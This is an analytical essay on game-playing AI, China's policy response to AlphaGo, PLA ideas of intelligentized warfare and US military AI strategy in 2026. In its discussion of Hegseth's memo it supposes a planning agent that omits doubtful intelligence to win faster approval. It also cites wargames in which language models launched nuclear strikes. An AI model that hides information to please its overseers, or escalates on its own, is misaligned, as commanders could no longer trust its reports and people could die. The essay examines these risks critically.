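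Pluribus, which Carnegie Mellon built with Facebook, moved to six-player tables in 2019. With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees anyone a result. Pluribus also started from a blueprint learned by self-play. Scientific American's *Humans Fold* credits a search that looked only a few moves ahead with making six players manageable. Over 12 days and 10,000 hands, Pluribus faced five professionals at a time from a group of 13. Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold’em* puts its winnings at 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Facebook AI calculated that, with each chip worth a dollar, this was about $5 a hand and $1,000 an hour. In a separate test, two other professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of the program and lost.

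Poker brought bluffing and concealment into the research, and Pluribus showed that a program could cope with several opponents at once. Brown and Sandholm listed military applications, negotiation and cybersecurity among real situations with hidden information. But a poker player has only a few options at a time and can stop to think.

### AlphaStar and its league

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build an army and command hundreds of units in real time, and each sees only the parts of the map that their own units can see. It was the first of these games to combine hidden forces with real-time play and many units. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, estimate that DeepMind's program AlphaStar had about 10<sup>26</sup> possible choices at each step, and a ten-minute game involves thousands of actions.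 A machine could win by clicking faster than any person, so DeepMind limited AlphaStar to about 22 actions every five seconds.

Learning without human examples failed in StarCraft II. A program that has learned to fight with ground troops will do worse at first if it starts building aircraft, and it is very unlikely to find by chance the thousands of correct steps that would make aircraft useful. AlphaStar therefore began by imitating recorded human games, which alone made it better than 84 per cent of ranked players. In shorter test runs, a version trained without human data had a rating of 149, compared with 1,540 for a version trained with all of it. The game's "very easy" computer opponent was rated 418.

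Plain self-play also ran into the rock-paper-scissors problem, here with armies that each beat some opponents and lose to others. In the test runs, it produced a program that had a high rating but could no longer reliably beat some of its earlier versions. Against the version it did worst against, it won an average of 46 per cent of games. Adding games against old opponents, and choosing the hard-to-beat ones more often, raised that to 71 per cent.

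For the full program, DeepMind ran a league. The main agents, one for each of the three armies in the game, trained against themselves and past versions of every agent in the league. Main exploiters trained only against the current main agents and learned to exploit their weaknesses. League exploiters looked for weaknesses common to the whole league. An exploiter didn't have to be good at StarCraft in general. If a surprise attack in the opening minutes beat the main agent, the exploiter would learn that attack, and the main agent would then have to learn to stop it. Twelve agents trained for 44 days, during which the league saved almost 900 frozen versions of them.

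The final AlphaStar played anonymously on the game's public server, where it won 61 of its last 90 rated games and finished above 99.8 per cent of ranked players. That is a lower standard than AlphaGo's, since a few hundredths of a per cent separate a very good player from the best in the world. An enemy in a long war would have repeated chances to learn how to exploit a program. Vinyals and colleagues point out that anonymous play didn't test whether AlphaStar's opponents could do this.

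### Stratego and the newest results

Stratego is a board wargame in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, from a marshal down to scouts, bombs and a flag. The opponent learns what a piece is only when it fights. There are more than 10<sup>33</sup> possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands for an opponent in Texas Hold'em, so Stratego hides far more than poker does. Players can also bluff by advancing a weak piece as if it were strong.

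DeepMind's program DeepNash came first, in 2022. The search that had worked for Go did not scale to the amount of hidden information in Stratego, as Google DeepMind (2022) explained, so DeepNash relied on what it had learned by self-play. To stop it from cycling between strategies, training rewarded it for staying close to a reference version of itself. Once its play had settled, the researchers made the new version the reference and repeated the process until its play stopped changing. According to *Stratego Master*, DeepNash won 97.1 per cent of 800 games against other programs and 84 per cent of its games against human experts on the website Gravon, which placed it third in the site's rankings. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the former world champion Vincent de Boer said he would expect it to do very well at the world championship.

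It never played there or beat the leading champion, but a much cheaper program, Ataraxos, did. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) announced Ataraxos in November 2025 in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, and have since published a longer account, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. The games were spread over three weeks, which gave Niemeijer time to look for weaknesses. He knew that the program would not adapt to him, and he was offered $100 for every win. The result is therefore stronger evidence than twenty games against one player would usually be. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 exhibition games at the 2025 world championship.

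Ataraxos starts training with large changes to its strategy and a strong pull towards random play, then reduces both. This keeps it from cycling through the same strategies while still letting it improve. Unlike DeepNash, it also searches during a game. A separate network predicts the hidden pieces, and the program simulates each candidate move against many such predictions, then adjusts its move probabilities based on the results. A move takes about 1.26 seconds. Training cost a few thousand dollars, about a five-hundredth of DeepNash's computing cost. Sokota and colleagues used the same techniques to set new records in three other games, including Hanabi, a cooperative card game.

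It has also become cheaper to train a program to play real-time games. In Generals.io, a simple online game, each player's army spreads over a grid from a hidden base and tries to capture the other's. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that trained for seven days on four graphics chips and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. In an earlier version of the work, Straka and Schmid stress that they used neither human examples nor a league. AlphaStar's designers might still have needed them, because StarCraft has many more kinds of unit and action. But training a program to handle hidden forces and a running clock no longer requires the budget of a company like Google.

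### From a won game to a checked answer

The large language models behind today's chatbots begin by imitating humans, much as AlphaGo did. They learn to predict the next word of human text, while AlphaGo's policy network learned to predict the next human move. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, then go through reinforcement learning, and a computer can check the results of many of the tasks. A mathematics problem is scored on whether the final answer is right, and a piece of code on whether it passes a set of tests.

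Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem and 4 of them reach the right number. Those 4 score 1 and the rest score 0, so the average is 0.25. One common method makes the words of the correct attempts more likely and those of the others less likely, in proportion to each score's distance from the average, which is 0.75 for the correct attempts and 0.25 for the others. Nobody has to grade the intermediate steps, just as nobody told AlphaGo which of its moves had won the game.

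The Chinese company DeepSeek published a training method of this kind in January 2025. Its model R1-Zero went from predicting text to reinforcement learning without training on worked solutions in between, and its score on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent.

At DeepMind the connection with games is more direct. Hassabis describes AlphaProof as the closest descendant of AlphaGo's design. It combines a language model with AlphaZero's reinforcement learning and search, and looks for proofs in a formal language, in which a computer can check every step. In 2024 AlphaProof and a geometry program together reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A version of Google's Gemini model reached the gold standard in 2025, with what Hassabis calls "an approach inspired by AlphaGo". He also says that the latest Gemini models use some of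 the techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero. Hassabis has an interest in linking his current products to his most famous program, and "inspired by" is vague, but his claim about AlphaProof is more specific because he names the parts it took from the earlier programs.

This training took reinforcement learning with an automatic score from games, but most of it isn't self-play, because a mathematics problem has no opponent. Game-playing programs now use techniques from language models too. Ataraxos and the Generals.io program are built on transformers, the type of network that made large language models possible. Sokota and colleagues also found that their program learned best how to arrange its pieces when training used only the final results of games. Researchers have seen the same unusual pattern in language models' reasoning.

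### What the programs had in common

Each of these programs trained in an exact simulation of the game it would be tested on. Ataraxos's Stratego simulator uses the same rules as the game on Niemeijer's screen, including the limits on how long one piece may chase another. The simulators are also extremely fast. The one for Stratego was designed to make about 10 million moves a second, and the one for Generals.io produces over 40 million frames a second on a single chip.

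Every game had a clear score, and a language model learning mathematics can be scored just as clearly. A model learning to write battle plans could not be, because the two sides can disagree about who won a battle, as Britain and Germany did after Jutland.

Programs could also fail in training with almost no consequences. Hassabis told Fast Company Middle East (2026) that games are "a microcosm of something important in real life" that people can practise many times. Ataraxos finished 163 million games in training. A person playing one game an hour, day and night, would need more than 18,000 years to play that many. Sokota and colleagues think practical AI is now within reach for many other strategic decisions with hidden information, but only those "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed".

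## The "Sputnik moment" and what AlphaGo changed in China

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. Writers have since called many events "Sputnik moments", sometimes meaning only that a foreign country did something impressive. In the strict sense, a Sputnik moment is an event that shocks the public, seems to put a rival in the lead, and prompts the state to start a large programme that it would otherwise have started later or not at all.

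Sputnik shocked Americans and made them think the Soviet Union was ahead. Lee recalls in his account of AlphaGo that they looked for the satellite in the night sky and tuned in to its radio signal. Some of the American response might have come anyway, though how much is less clear. The United States had already announced a satellite project in 1955. Sputnik sped it up, and the first American satellite launched less than four months later. Sputnik also prompted new programmes. Within a year the United States had founded the space agency NASA, passed a law to pay for more science teaching, and set up ARPA, which later paid for much of American AI research. President Kennedy proposed a Moon landing only in May 1961, a month after the Soviet Union shocked Americans again by putting the first person in space.

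### The Chinese audience

Lee's widely repeated figure of 280 million Chinese viewers for the match in Seoul seems to come from a Google estimate of April 2016. Power (2016), in *The Power Report*, a column in an American Go magazine, gave 280 million as the "cumulative live audience" for all five games, including YouTube and broadcasts across the Far East, which would include viewers in South Korea and Japan. If Google added the games together, it counted viewers once for each game they watched, and the average audience was 56 million a game. A worldwide total of 280 million would also fit Hassabis's "over 200 million".

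Google estimated that 60 million people in China watched the first game, according to The Jakarta Post's *Go-playing program AlphaGo defeats human champion 4-1* (2016). That is about one person in 23. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) reports that searches for "artificial intelligence" on Baidu, China's main search engine, had their biggest rise of 2016 just after AlphaGo won. So the public was shocked, even if the usual number exaggerates how much. AlphaGo also came from a British laboratory with an American owner, and China had nothing to match it. Kania mentions a Chinese team that planned to challenge AlphaGo with its own program but apparently never managed to.

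The 2016 match is a better candidate for a public shock than the match against Ke Jie in May 2017, which few people in China could watch live. Censors told websites that the 2017 match "may not be broadcast live in any form and without exception". Sixth Tone reported that the state broadcaster and the video site Youku did not show it, although keen fans found other ways to follow the games. Official media covered the match at length, so the censors were not trying to hide the result. Ding suggests that the government was protecting national pride. Kania thinks the problem may have been Google, which had left the Chinese market in 2010 after disputes over censorship and hacking, and whose services China still blocked.

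### Witnesses to a change of policy

The most direct evidence that AlphaGo changed policy comes from two professors who advised on China's national AI plan. They told The New York Times in July 2017 that AlphaGo's mastery of Go had been a "Sputnik moment", and that officials had immediately begun to reconsider their AI strategy.

Many later accounts rest on that one interview. Ding, Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI* and CNAS (2017), a page from a Washington think tank, all cite it. Quartz says the defeats "played a role" in the plan, while CNAS says they "galvanized" politicians. As Quartz points out, the newspaper did not name the professors. They were in a good position to know what had happened, but outsiders cannot check which officials they had met, or whether those officials were already planning to spend more on AI.

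Lee, who ran a venture capital fund in Beijing, writes that China "plunged into an artificial-intelligence fever" overnight, though he concedes that the excitement did not quite match America's in 1957. His best evidence is that Chinese investors supplied 48 per cent of the world's venture funding for AI in 2017, passing American investors for the first time. But a boom was already under way before the match, so AlphaGo could not have started it. Ding cites a count in which the years 2014 to 2016, two of them before the match, produced more new Chinese AI companies, and more investment in them, than all earlier years together.

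### The plan of July 2017

China's cabinet, the State Council, released the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* on 20 July 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives the plan's targets for three dates.

| Year | Aim for China | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the most advanced countries | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
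| 2025 | Ahead of the world in some areas | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | The world's main centre of AI innovation | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

Ding compares the plan's 2020 target for the core AI industry with a market research estimate of about 15 billion yuan for 2017. By that comparison, the plan called for tenfold growth in three years. The plan describes AI as "a new focus of international competition" and a way to strengthen national defence. It also sets out hopes for AI in hospitals, courts, pensions and factories.

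The opening part of the plan, which explains why China needs it, mentions the mobile internet, big data, supercomputing and brain science, but not Go or AlphaGo. This is weak evidence against AlphaGo's influence, because a government that had kept Google's match off the air was unlikely to name it as the reason for a national strategy. The dates of earlier policies are more useful evidence.

### What China had already begun

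| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | The State Council issues Internet Plus, a policy for putting industry online, which includes AI. Three senior engineers discuss a project they call "AI 2.0". |
| December 2015 | The Chinese Academy of Engineering approves a study of AI 2.0. |
| 9–15 March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol. |
| 22 March 2016 | The study holds its first full meeting. |
| April 2016 | Three ministries publish a plan for the robotics industry. |
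| May 2016 | The government issues a three-year AI plan under Internet Plus. The academy's group asks for a national AI programme. |
| July 2016 | The government announces 15 science "megaprojects". AI is not among them. |
| October 2016 | The White House publishes the first of three reports on AI. |
| February 2017 | The government adds AI 2.0 as a sixteenth megaproject. |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie. |
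| July 2017 | The State Council releases the national plan. |

The entries for the engineers' study come from slides published by Beijing Normal University (2019). They show that Pan Yunhe, a computer scientist who later chaired the national plan's advisory committee, had approval for the study three months before the match in Seoul. DeepMind kept AlphaGo's earlier win over Fan Hui secret until 27 January 2016, so the academy could not have been reacting to that win either.

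AlphaGo could still have changed what the group did next. At its first meeting, a week after the last game in Seoul, the group decided to send the government a proposal for a national programme, which was a large step up from a study. The slides give a different reason for this decision, an unnamed leader's advice that AI research should "lay eggs along the way", meaning that it should produce useful things before reaching its final goal. By 17 July the group was hearing the central leadership's response. In September, Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016) reported that the science ministry had commissioned the academy to draw up a strategy for leading in AI by 2030. The final plan had the same target year, and the academy was working towards it eight months before Ke Jie played AlphaGo.

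The ministries behind Internet Plus were also preparing a three-year AI plan. *The Age of “Weak AI Plus” Has Arrived* (2016), a Chinese science journal article that began with the excitement over AlphaGo, reported that they were hurrying to finish it. The *“Internet Plus” AI Three-Year Implementation Plan* cites the July 2015 policy as its basis. It aimed to bring China's AI technology and industry level with the rest of the world by 2018, two years earlier than the target in the national plan. China therefore already had the ambition to catch up before 2017. The national plan of 2017 added the aim of becoming the world's main AI centre by 2030, much larger sums, and the emphasis on national security.

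The list of megaprojects makes it harder to believe that AlphaGo had a strong effect. If the match had caused something like the American panic of 1957, AI should have been on the list four months later, but it wasn't. Quantum communication and brain science were included without any televised defeat to draw attention to them. The government might have finished most of the list before the match in March, but even so, it took another seven months to add AI.

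In those seven months the White House published its report. Ding notes another large rise in Baidu searches for AI that October, and cites analysts who found similarities between the American reports and the Chinese plan. The Hoover Institution essay that partly credits AlphaGo for China's policy also says that these early American steps made Beijing more afraid of falling behind. Chinese officials therefore had at least two reasons to worry about American AI in late 2016, AlphaGo and the American reports.

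Some of the plan's translators saw it mainly as a product of Chinese bureaucracy. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Rogier Creemers contrasts it with the American Moon programme, which had a single clear goal. He compares the plan to a list for Santa Claus, with some phrases included only to soothe rival agencies. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster add that the science ministry was losing influence and used AI to stay relevant. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) argues that the government was following private companies, which had invested heavily in AI well before the plan. It also cites national campaigns for the "internet of things" in 2008 and big data in 2013 that seemed to fade away.

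China's government therefore produces large technology plans fairly often, so one for AI is not much evidence of a shock. But frequent planning does not explain why AI became a priority so quickly. AI had a three-year plan within a broader internet policy in May 2016, and its own cabinet strategy 14 months later. The professors' account would help explain that speed, as would the American reports and the science ministry's ambitions.

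### The PLA before and after Seoul

Chinese officers were interested in AI, and even in using it to help commanders, before they had heard of AlphaGo. On 28 January 2016, six weeks before the match in Seoul, the PLA's official newspaper published an article by Pang Hongliang titled "The Intelligentisation Military Revolution Starts to Dawn". DeepMind had announced Fan Hui's defeat only the day before, so there was almost no time to write the article in response. A month earlier, the People's Daily had profiled Liu Zhong of the National University of Defense Technology, who was working on what the headline called an "external brain" for military command.

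Some of this interest came from watching the United States. In 2014 the Pentagon announced its Third Offset Strategy, an attempt to stay ahead of China and Russia with new technology, including AI. Ding writes that the Chinese military responded by shifting its modernisation plans towards AI. The Hoover essay traces Chinese military research on AI back to a state science programme that began in the 1980s.

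The match did change what officers talked about. In April 2016 strategists from the PLA's Academy of Military Science and the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, took part in a workshop on AlphaGo's games against Lee Sedol and their implications for military command. In August the commission's Joint Staff Department published a commentary on how the PLA should improve joint command. According to the Hoover essay, the department said AlphaGo's victory demonstrated AI's great potential in commanding operations, running wargames and supporting decisions.

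Kania reports that PLA strategists saw AlphaGo as a machine that could analyse and plan at the level of complexity found in war. The comparison came easily to them because Go has long been associated with strategy in China. Beating a Go master also seems closer to a general's job than recognising tanks in photographs, which is a clerk's job done faster. However, AlphaGo had never had to deal with hidden information or disrupted supply lines.

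Kania's remark about the influence of a game therefore fits the PLA's discussion of command quite well, but it overstates the game's role in starting the PLA's interest in AI. Seminars also require little commitment, so they show what impressed senior officers but not whether the PLA bought anything it would not have bought otherwise.

The civilian plan gave the PLA a place in national AI policy. New America found three PLA organisations in the office the government set up to carry out the plan, and Liu Zhong joined Pan Yunhe's advisory committee.

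### The alarm in Washington

Americans reacted to the Chinese plan within days. The Axios headline *China declares AI war with U.S* exaggerated a mostly industrial plan, but the article raised a real worry. The Obama administration had put unclassified federal spending on AI research at about $1 billion a year, China apparently meant to spend much more, and the Trump administration was trying to cut science budgets. The South China Morning Post's *Here’s why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory* noted that people were now calling the plan a Sputnik moment for Washington.

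American writers also used the story of AlphaGo to explain why the plan was dangerous. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* says China learned from the match that AI would be critical to economic and military superiority, and that it was behind. In this version the plan looks like an emergency programme aimed at the United States. Creemers had warned against reading it as a bid for world domination, since the Chinese government was mostly thinking about problems such as the cost of health care for an ageing population. The more alarming reading better supported the case for more spending by Washington.

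In February 2019 President Trump signed an order that began the American AI Initiative, partly because of worry about China, according to the Hoover essay. The order directed federal agencies to make AI a priority but gave them no new money, which makes it a poor parallel to the creation of NASA after Sputnik.

The next Sputnik moment came in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed close to the best American ones on several tests at a much lower cost. The American investor Marc Andreessen called R1 a Sputnik moment. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost 17 per cent of its market value in a day. Alice Han's *China's AI Sputnik moment is not what it seems*, published in Engelsberg Ideas, puts the fall in American technology shares at $1 trillion.

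There was a shock, and a rival seemed to be catching up, but the large American projects of that winter were not a response to it. A commission that advises Congress on China had already proposed a "Manhattan Project" for AI in November 2024. Stargate, a $500 billion private plan for data centres, launched at the White House the day after R1's release and six days before the market fell, so it must have been planned earlier. Han suggests that historians may come to see AlphaGo as the true Sputnik moment. She also calls companies like DeepSeek "a product of Chinese fears of US AI supremacy", although by her own account DeepSeek's founder came to AI from stock trading and built the company in the private sector.

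### Cause, accelerator or symbol

Internet Plus, Pan's study and the PLA's interest all came before AlphaGo, so AlphaGo did not cause China's turn to AI. It probably sped up the civilian plan. The professors said so, and Pan's group decided to ask for a national programme only a week after the match. But the White House reports and the science ministry's ambitions also hastened the plan, so AlphaGo could have brought it forward by a few months or a couple of years. Of the three groups, the PLA's writers on command show the clearest effect, because they named AlphaGo in their own work.

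AlphaGo's importance as a symbol is easier to establish. For *This is China's Sputnik moment*, Meng (2023) studied policy documents and news reports and did fieldwork in two Chinese cities. She argues that international investors and the Chinese state had come to talk about AI in similar ways. The Sputnik story suits both groups because investors like Lee can use it to present AI as a historic opportunity, and officials can use it to present AI as a national duty. The story could have helped raise money even if AlphaGo hadn't changed anyone's mind.

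A few documents could settle much of this. If the version of Pan's study that the academy approved in December 2015 already proposed a national programme, AlphaGo made little difference to the civilian plan. If the leadership's written response in the summer of 2016 mentioned the match, the professors were probably right. The best evidence on the PLA would be its research contracts from 2015 to 2017. A jump in spending on command software after March 2016, without a similar jump for drones and image recognition, would be hard to explain by the Third Offset alone.

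## Intelligentized warfare and other ideas of an AI revolution in war

Chinese officers had included AI in their account of modern war before AlphaGo gave them an example to discuss. In that account, armed forces modernize in three overlapping phases. Mechanization brings engines, informatization brings computers and networks, and intelligentization (*zhinenghua*) brings AI. Bresnick (2024) notes in *China’s Military AI Roadblocks* that the PLA has published no official guidance on how intelligentized war would work and keeps its definitions vague on purpose. An imaginary attack on a warship roughly illustrates these terms.

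| Phase | How a force might attack the ship |
|---|---|
| Mechanized | A bomber crew flies out, searches the sea by eye and drops its bombs. |
| Informatized | A satellite finds the ship, a network passes its position to a missile battery, and an officer orders the launch. |
| Intelligentized | Software combines reports from many sensors and proposes a plan. Drones divide the targets among themselves while an officer supervises. |

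The PLA was slow to informatize. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) reports that the PLA feared AI would open another "generational gap" between its forces and America's, but also saw a chance to catch up. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who ran the science and technology commission of China's high command, warned that "whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted" and described the chance to catch up with a Chinese phrase about overtaking another car on a bend.

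### Speed, swarms and the "singularity"

PLA writers hoped above all to speed up command. Many drew on John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who described fighting as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting (working out what the observations mean), deciding and acting. A side that completes the cycle faster can act on the present situation while its opponent is still reacting to an old one. Kania found several Chinese articles that closely analysed Deep Green, a DARPA project of the mid-2000s. DARPA wanted it to suggest plans to a commander during a battle and predict how each would turn out, much as a chess program does with moves, though a chess program has exact rules to predict from.

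A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate instead of each following its own pilot. Kania thought the PLA might use swarms to overwhelm the defences of American aircraft carriers. Suppose 40 drones reach a ship within 20 seconds, and an officer needs five seconds to check and approve each shot. Even if every shot hits, the officer can stop only four drones. To stop the rest, the ship's computer has to choose targets without waiting for approval, which some ships' missile defences can already do.

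Some PLA thinkers expected the same problem to spread to war as a whole. They wrote of a battlefield "singularity", after which human minds could no longer keep up with the fighting. People would then move from being "in the loop", where they approve each action, to being "on the loop", where they supervise the machines and can step in. In the ship example, an officer on the loop would have 20 seconds to notice that the computer was shooting at the wrong target.

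Kania found no agreement within the PLA on taking people out of decisions, though she thought it might prove more willing to do so than the American forces. By her account, senior commanders tend to distrust their subordinates and already use networks to send orders directly to units several levels down, so software that replaces junior officers' judgement might appeal to them. But the same distrust may make them unwilling to delegate to a machine. The Communist Party, which the PLA serves, also worries about what machines might do. In 2017 the internet company Tencent shut down two chatbots after they produced replies critical of the Party.

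### From a speech to a textbook

Xi Jinping gave intelligentization the Party's backing in October 2017. In his report to the 19th Party Congress, he told the PLA to achieve basic mechanization and make progress on informatization by 2020, and to speed up intelligentization. The PLA was therefore working on all three phases at once, and some of its units still needed modern vehicles.

The idea reached the teaching of senior officers in August 2020, when the PLA's National Defense University revised its textbook *The Science of Military Strategy*. In China Brief's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook*, the American analyst Joel Wuthnow compared it with the 2017 edition. The new edition cited the shift towards intelligentized war as one reason for the revision, and most chapters on the separate services now included intelligentization among their requirements. But the book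 was only ten pages longer, at 452 pages, and still described current conflicts as informatized wars with growing "intelligentized features". Wuthnow did not consider the new edition a fundamental rethinking of strategy.

Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, two professors at the same university, went much further in *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, published in the PLA's newspaper, PLA Daily, on 21 January 2025. Hu, a major general, had designed the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. The two professors rejected the view that AI only improves existing weapons. They expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined as AI on a par with human intelligence, to change war far more than mechanization or informatization had, mainly because it would speed up science and technology.

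Most of the article, however, is about dangers. Rong and Hu thought that better intelligence might prevent some wars that begin with a miscalculation, but might also make leaders overconfident. If AGI helps the attacker more than the defender, the best defence is to strike first. They also saw a dilemma in deterrence, because letting AGI fire weapons leaves life-and-death decisions to machines, but refusing to do so makes an army much less frightening to its enemies. They mentioned wargaming research in which language models launched nuclear attacks even from a neutral position. Rong and Hu concluded that people must keep control of AI and align it with human values.

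The article's English translator found no visible follow-up to it, and describes PLA writing as moving towards practical questions, such as how to use DeepSeek's models. Xi's language is also fairly measured. On 30 July 2026 he told the Politburo, the Party's leadership, that the PLA should "gradually build an intelligent military system", according to *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (Varma, 2026).

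The role of commanders remains unsettled. PLA Daily has long told its readers that AI cannot replace them. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) doubts that this assurance will hold. In August 2026 the news site InternetUA described two new articles in *China Military Science*, China's leading defence journal. In one, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the army's engineering university, wanted algorithms to produce the best plans and AI to automate decisions in real time. The other article put more weight on helping human commanders process information and draw up their own plans.

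### The American version

The PLA took some of these ideas from the United States, including the distinction between people in and on the loop. Its researchers closely followed the Third Offset Strategy, which Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel launched in November 2014. An offset is a technical lead that makes up for an enemy's strength elsewhere. In the 1950s the United States relied on nuclear weapons to offset the Soviet Union's larger army, and from the 1970s it developed guided weapons and stealth aircraft for the same purpose. By 2014 China and Russia had guided weapons too. Hagel's deputy, Robert Work, hoped to regain the lead with AI and robots.

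Work took one of his main examples from chess. After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which a person and a computer play as partners. Players called these teams centaurs. In a 2005 tournament, two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat teams that included grandmasters. Work concluded that people and machines would fight better together than either could alone. Kania describes the American approach of the time as a "centaur model".

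Chess has since become a poor example for Work's purpose. Programs are now so strong that a human partner usually adds little and may do harm by overruling a good move. If war developed in the same way, the PLA's writers on the singularity would be right. But a chess program can replace its human partner because it is given all the rules and the position of every piece. In war, an officer may know something that is missing from the software's data, such as that the trucks on the screen belong to an aid agency.

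In 2017 Work gave Project Maven, which was set up to search drone video, the grander official name of Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team.

Congress created a National Security Commission on AI in 2018, chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, with Work as his deputy. In their final report of March 2021, the commissioners warned that America was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the age of AI, and urged the armed forces to be "AI-ready" by 2025. They argued that without AI, people could not defend against swarms, missiles and cyberattacks at machine speed. But they also wanted more testing and a public promise that only a human could authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

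### Hegseth's strategy of January 2026

Hegseth's memorandum is as urgent as the commission but much less cautious. He writes that America already leads in military AI and must build on that lead by becoming "AI-first", which means redesigning the work of the armed forces around AI instead of adding AI to existing procedures. To show how, he orders seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each with a single person in charge. These leaders must report progress every month and give users a first demonstration within six months.

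| Project | Area | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Fighting | Elite units and technology companies test new ways to fight with AI and against it. |
| Agent Network | Fighting | AI agents help to manage battles, from planning a campaign to hitting a target. |
| Ender's Foundry | Fighting | Developers build better simulations and connect them more closely to real operations. |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Engineers turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". |
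| Project Grant | Intelligence | Planners replace fixed deterrence with "dynamic pressure". |
| GenAI.mil | Administration | Three million soldiers and civilian staff get access to leading AI models. |
| Enterprise Agents | Administration | Staff learn to build AI agents for office work. |

The descriptions are short, and Project Grant's is close to meaningless without the classified details. The department-wide rules are clearer. Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of their public release. Any office that refuses a request for data from the Pentagon's chief AI official has seven days to justify the refusal. Exercises that don't make real use of AI may lose funding. A "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that isn't in statute, and Hegseth's list of possible "blockers" includes testing and certification. He also orders that contracts permit "any lawful use" of suppliers'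 AI.

Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend. If a planning agent learned that officers approve its plans sooner when it leaves out doubtful intelligence, it would produce worse plans while appearing more efficient. Hegseth doesn't define alignment, estimate either risk, or distinguish between kinds of software. His judgement is reasonable for software that summarises maintenance records, where a mistake might waste an afternoon, but much harder to defend for software that helps to choose targets.

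His measures of success add to the problem. Department of War officials must track how quickly they deploy AI, how much people use it and what effect it has on missions, and future funding for projects will depend largely on the figures for use and effect. The published text contains no comparable measure of how often a system is wrong. A project leader who spends two months on extra tests will look slow every month and may get no credit for preventing an accident.

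The department has moved unevenly since then. In June 2026, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) described software of the kind that Agent Network was meant to encourage and reported continuing concerns about how to govern such agents. GenAI.mil offered Google's Gemini first and added Grok and ChatGPT on 31 August after a long wait, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

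The Pentagon's work on AI safeguards is well behind. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports findings from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. In February 2026, the division responsible for the safe and lawful use of AI had filled three of its ten posts. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were incomplete. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Much of this delay came before Hegseth's memorandum, so he cannot have caused all of it, but he chose to speed up adoption while the division meant to check it was short of staff.

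Rong and Hu called for aligned AI a year before Hegseth accepted imperfect alignment, but this doesn't show that China's armed forces are more careful than America's. Two professors risk little by writing a cautious essay, whereas Hegseth was giving orders to three million people. A fair comparison would need the PLA's own orders, which are secret.

### Putin's remark about ruling the world

Accounts of this contest usually bring in Russia by quoting what Vladimir Putin said of AI in September 2017: "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, quoted him in the preface to Kania's report immediately after mentioning the American and Chinese plans for AI, which makes Russia sound like a third power joining a race.

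Putin was talking to schoolchildren in a televised lesson on careers and science, held in Yaroslavl on 1 September, the first day of the Russian school year. He told them that AI brought enormous opportunities and threats that were hard to predict. After the famous sentence, he said that nobody should have a monopoly on AI and promised that if Russia led, it would share its knowledge with the world, as it did with nuclear technology. He may not have meant the promise, but people usually leave it out when they quote the sentence as a plan for conquest.

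Russia's spending did not then match an ambition to rule the world through AI. Putin approved a national AI strategy two years later, in October 2019, and most of it concerned the economy, research and education. Russian military planners hoped unmanned systems would make up 30 per cent of the forces' equipment by 2025. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western governments tightened their restrictions on chip sales to Russia, and the Russian digital minister said that about 100,000 IT specialists had left the country that year. Russia has since built drones in huge numbers for the war, but no Russian company has produced a frontier model.

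### The argument that AI will force people out of decisions

Hegseth, the American commission and the PLA's writers on the singularity rely on parts of the same argument. AI lets an army decide faster, and the army that decides faster wins battles. People are the slowest part of a decision, so an army that insists on human approval will lose to one that doesn't. The country that leads in AI will therefore win.

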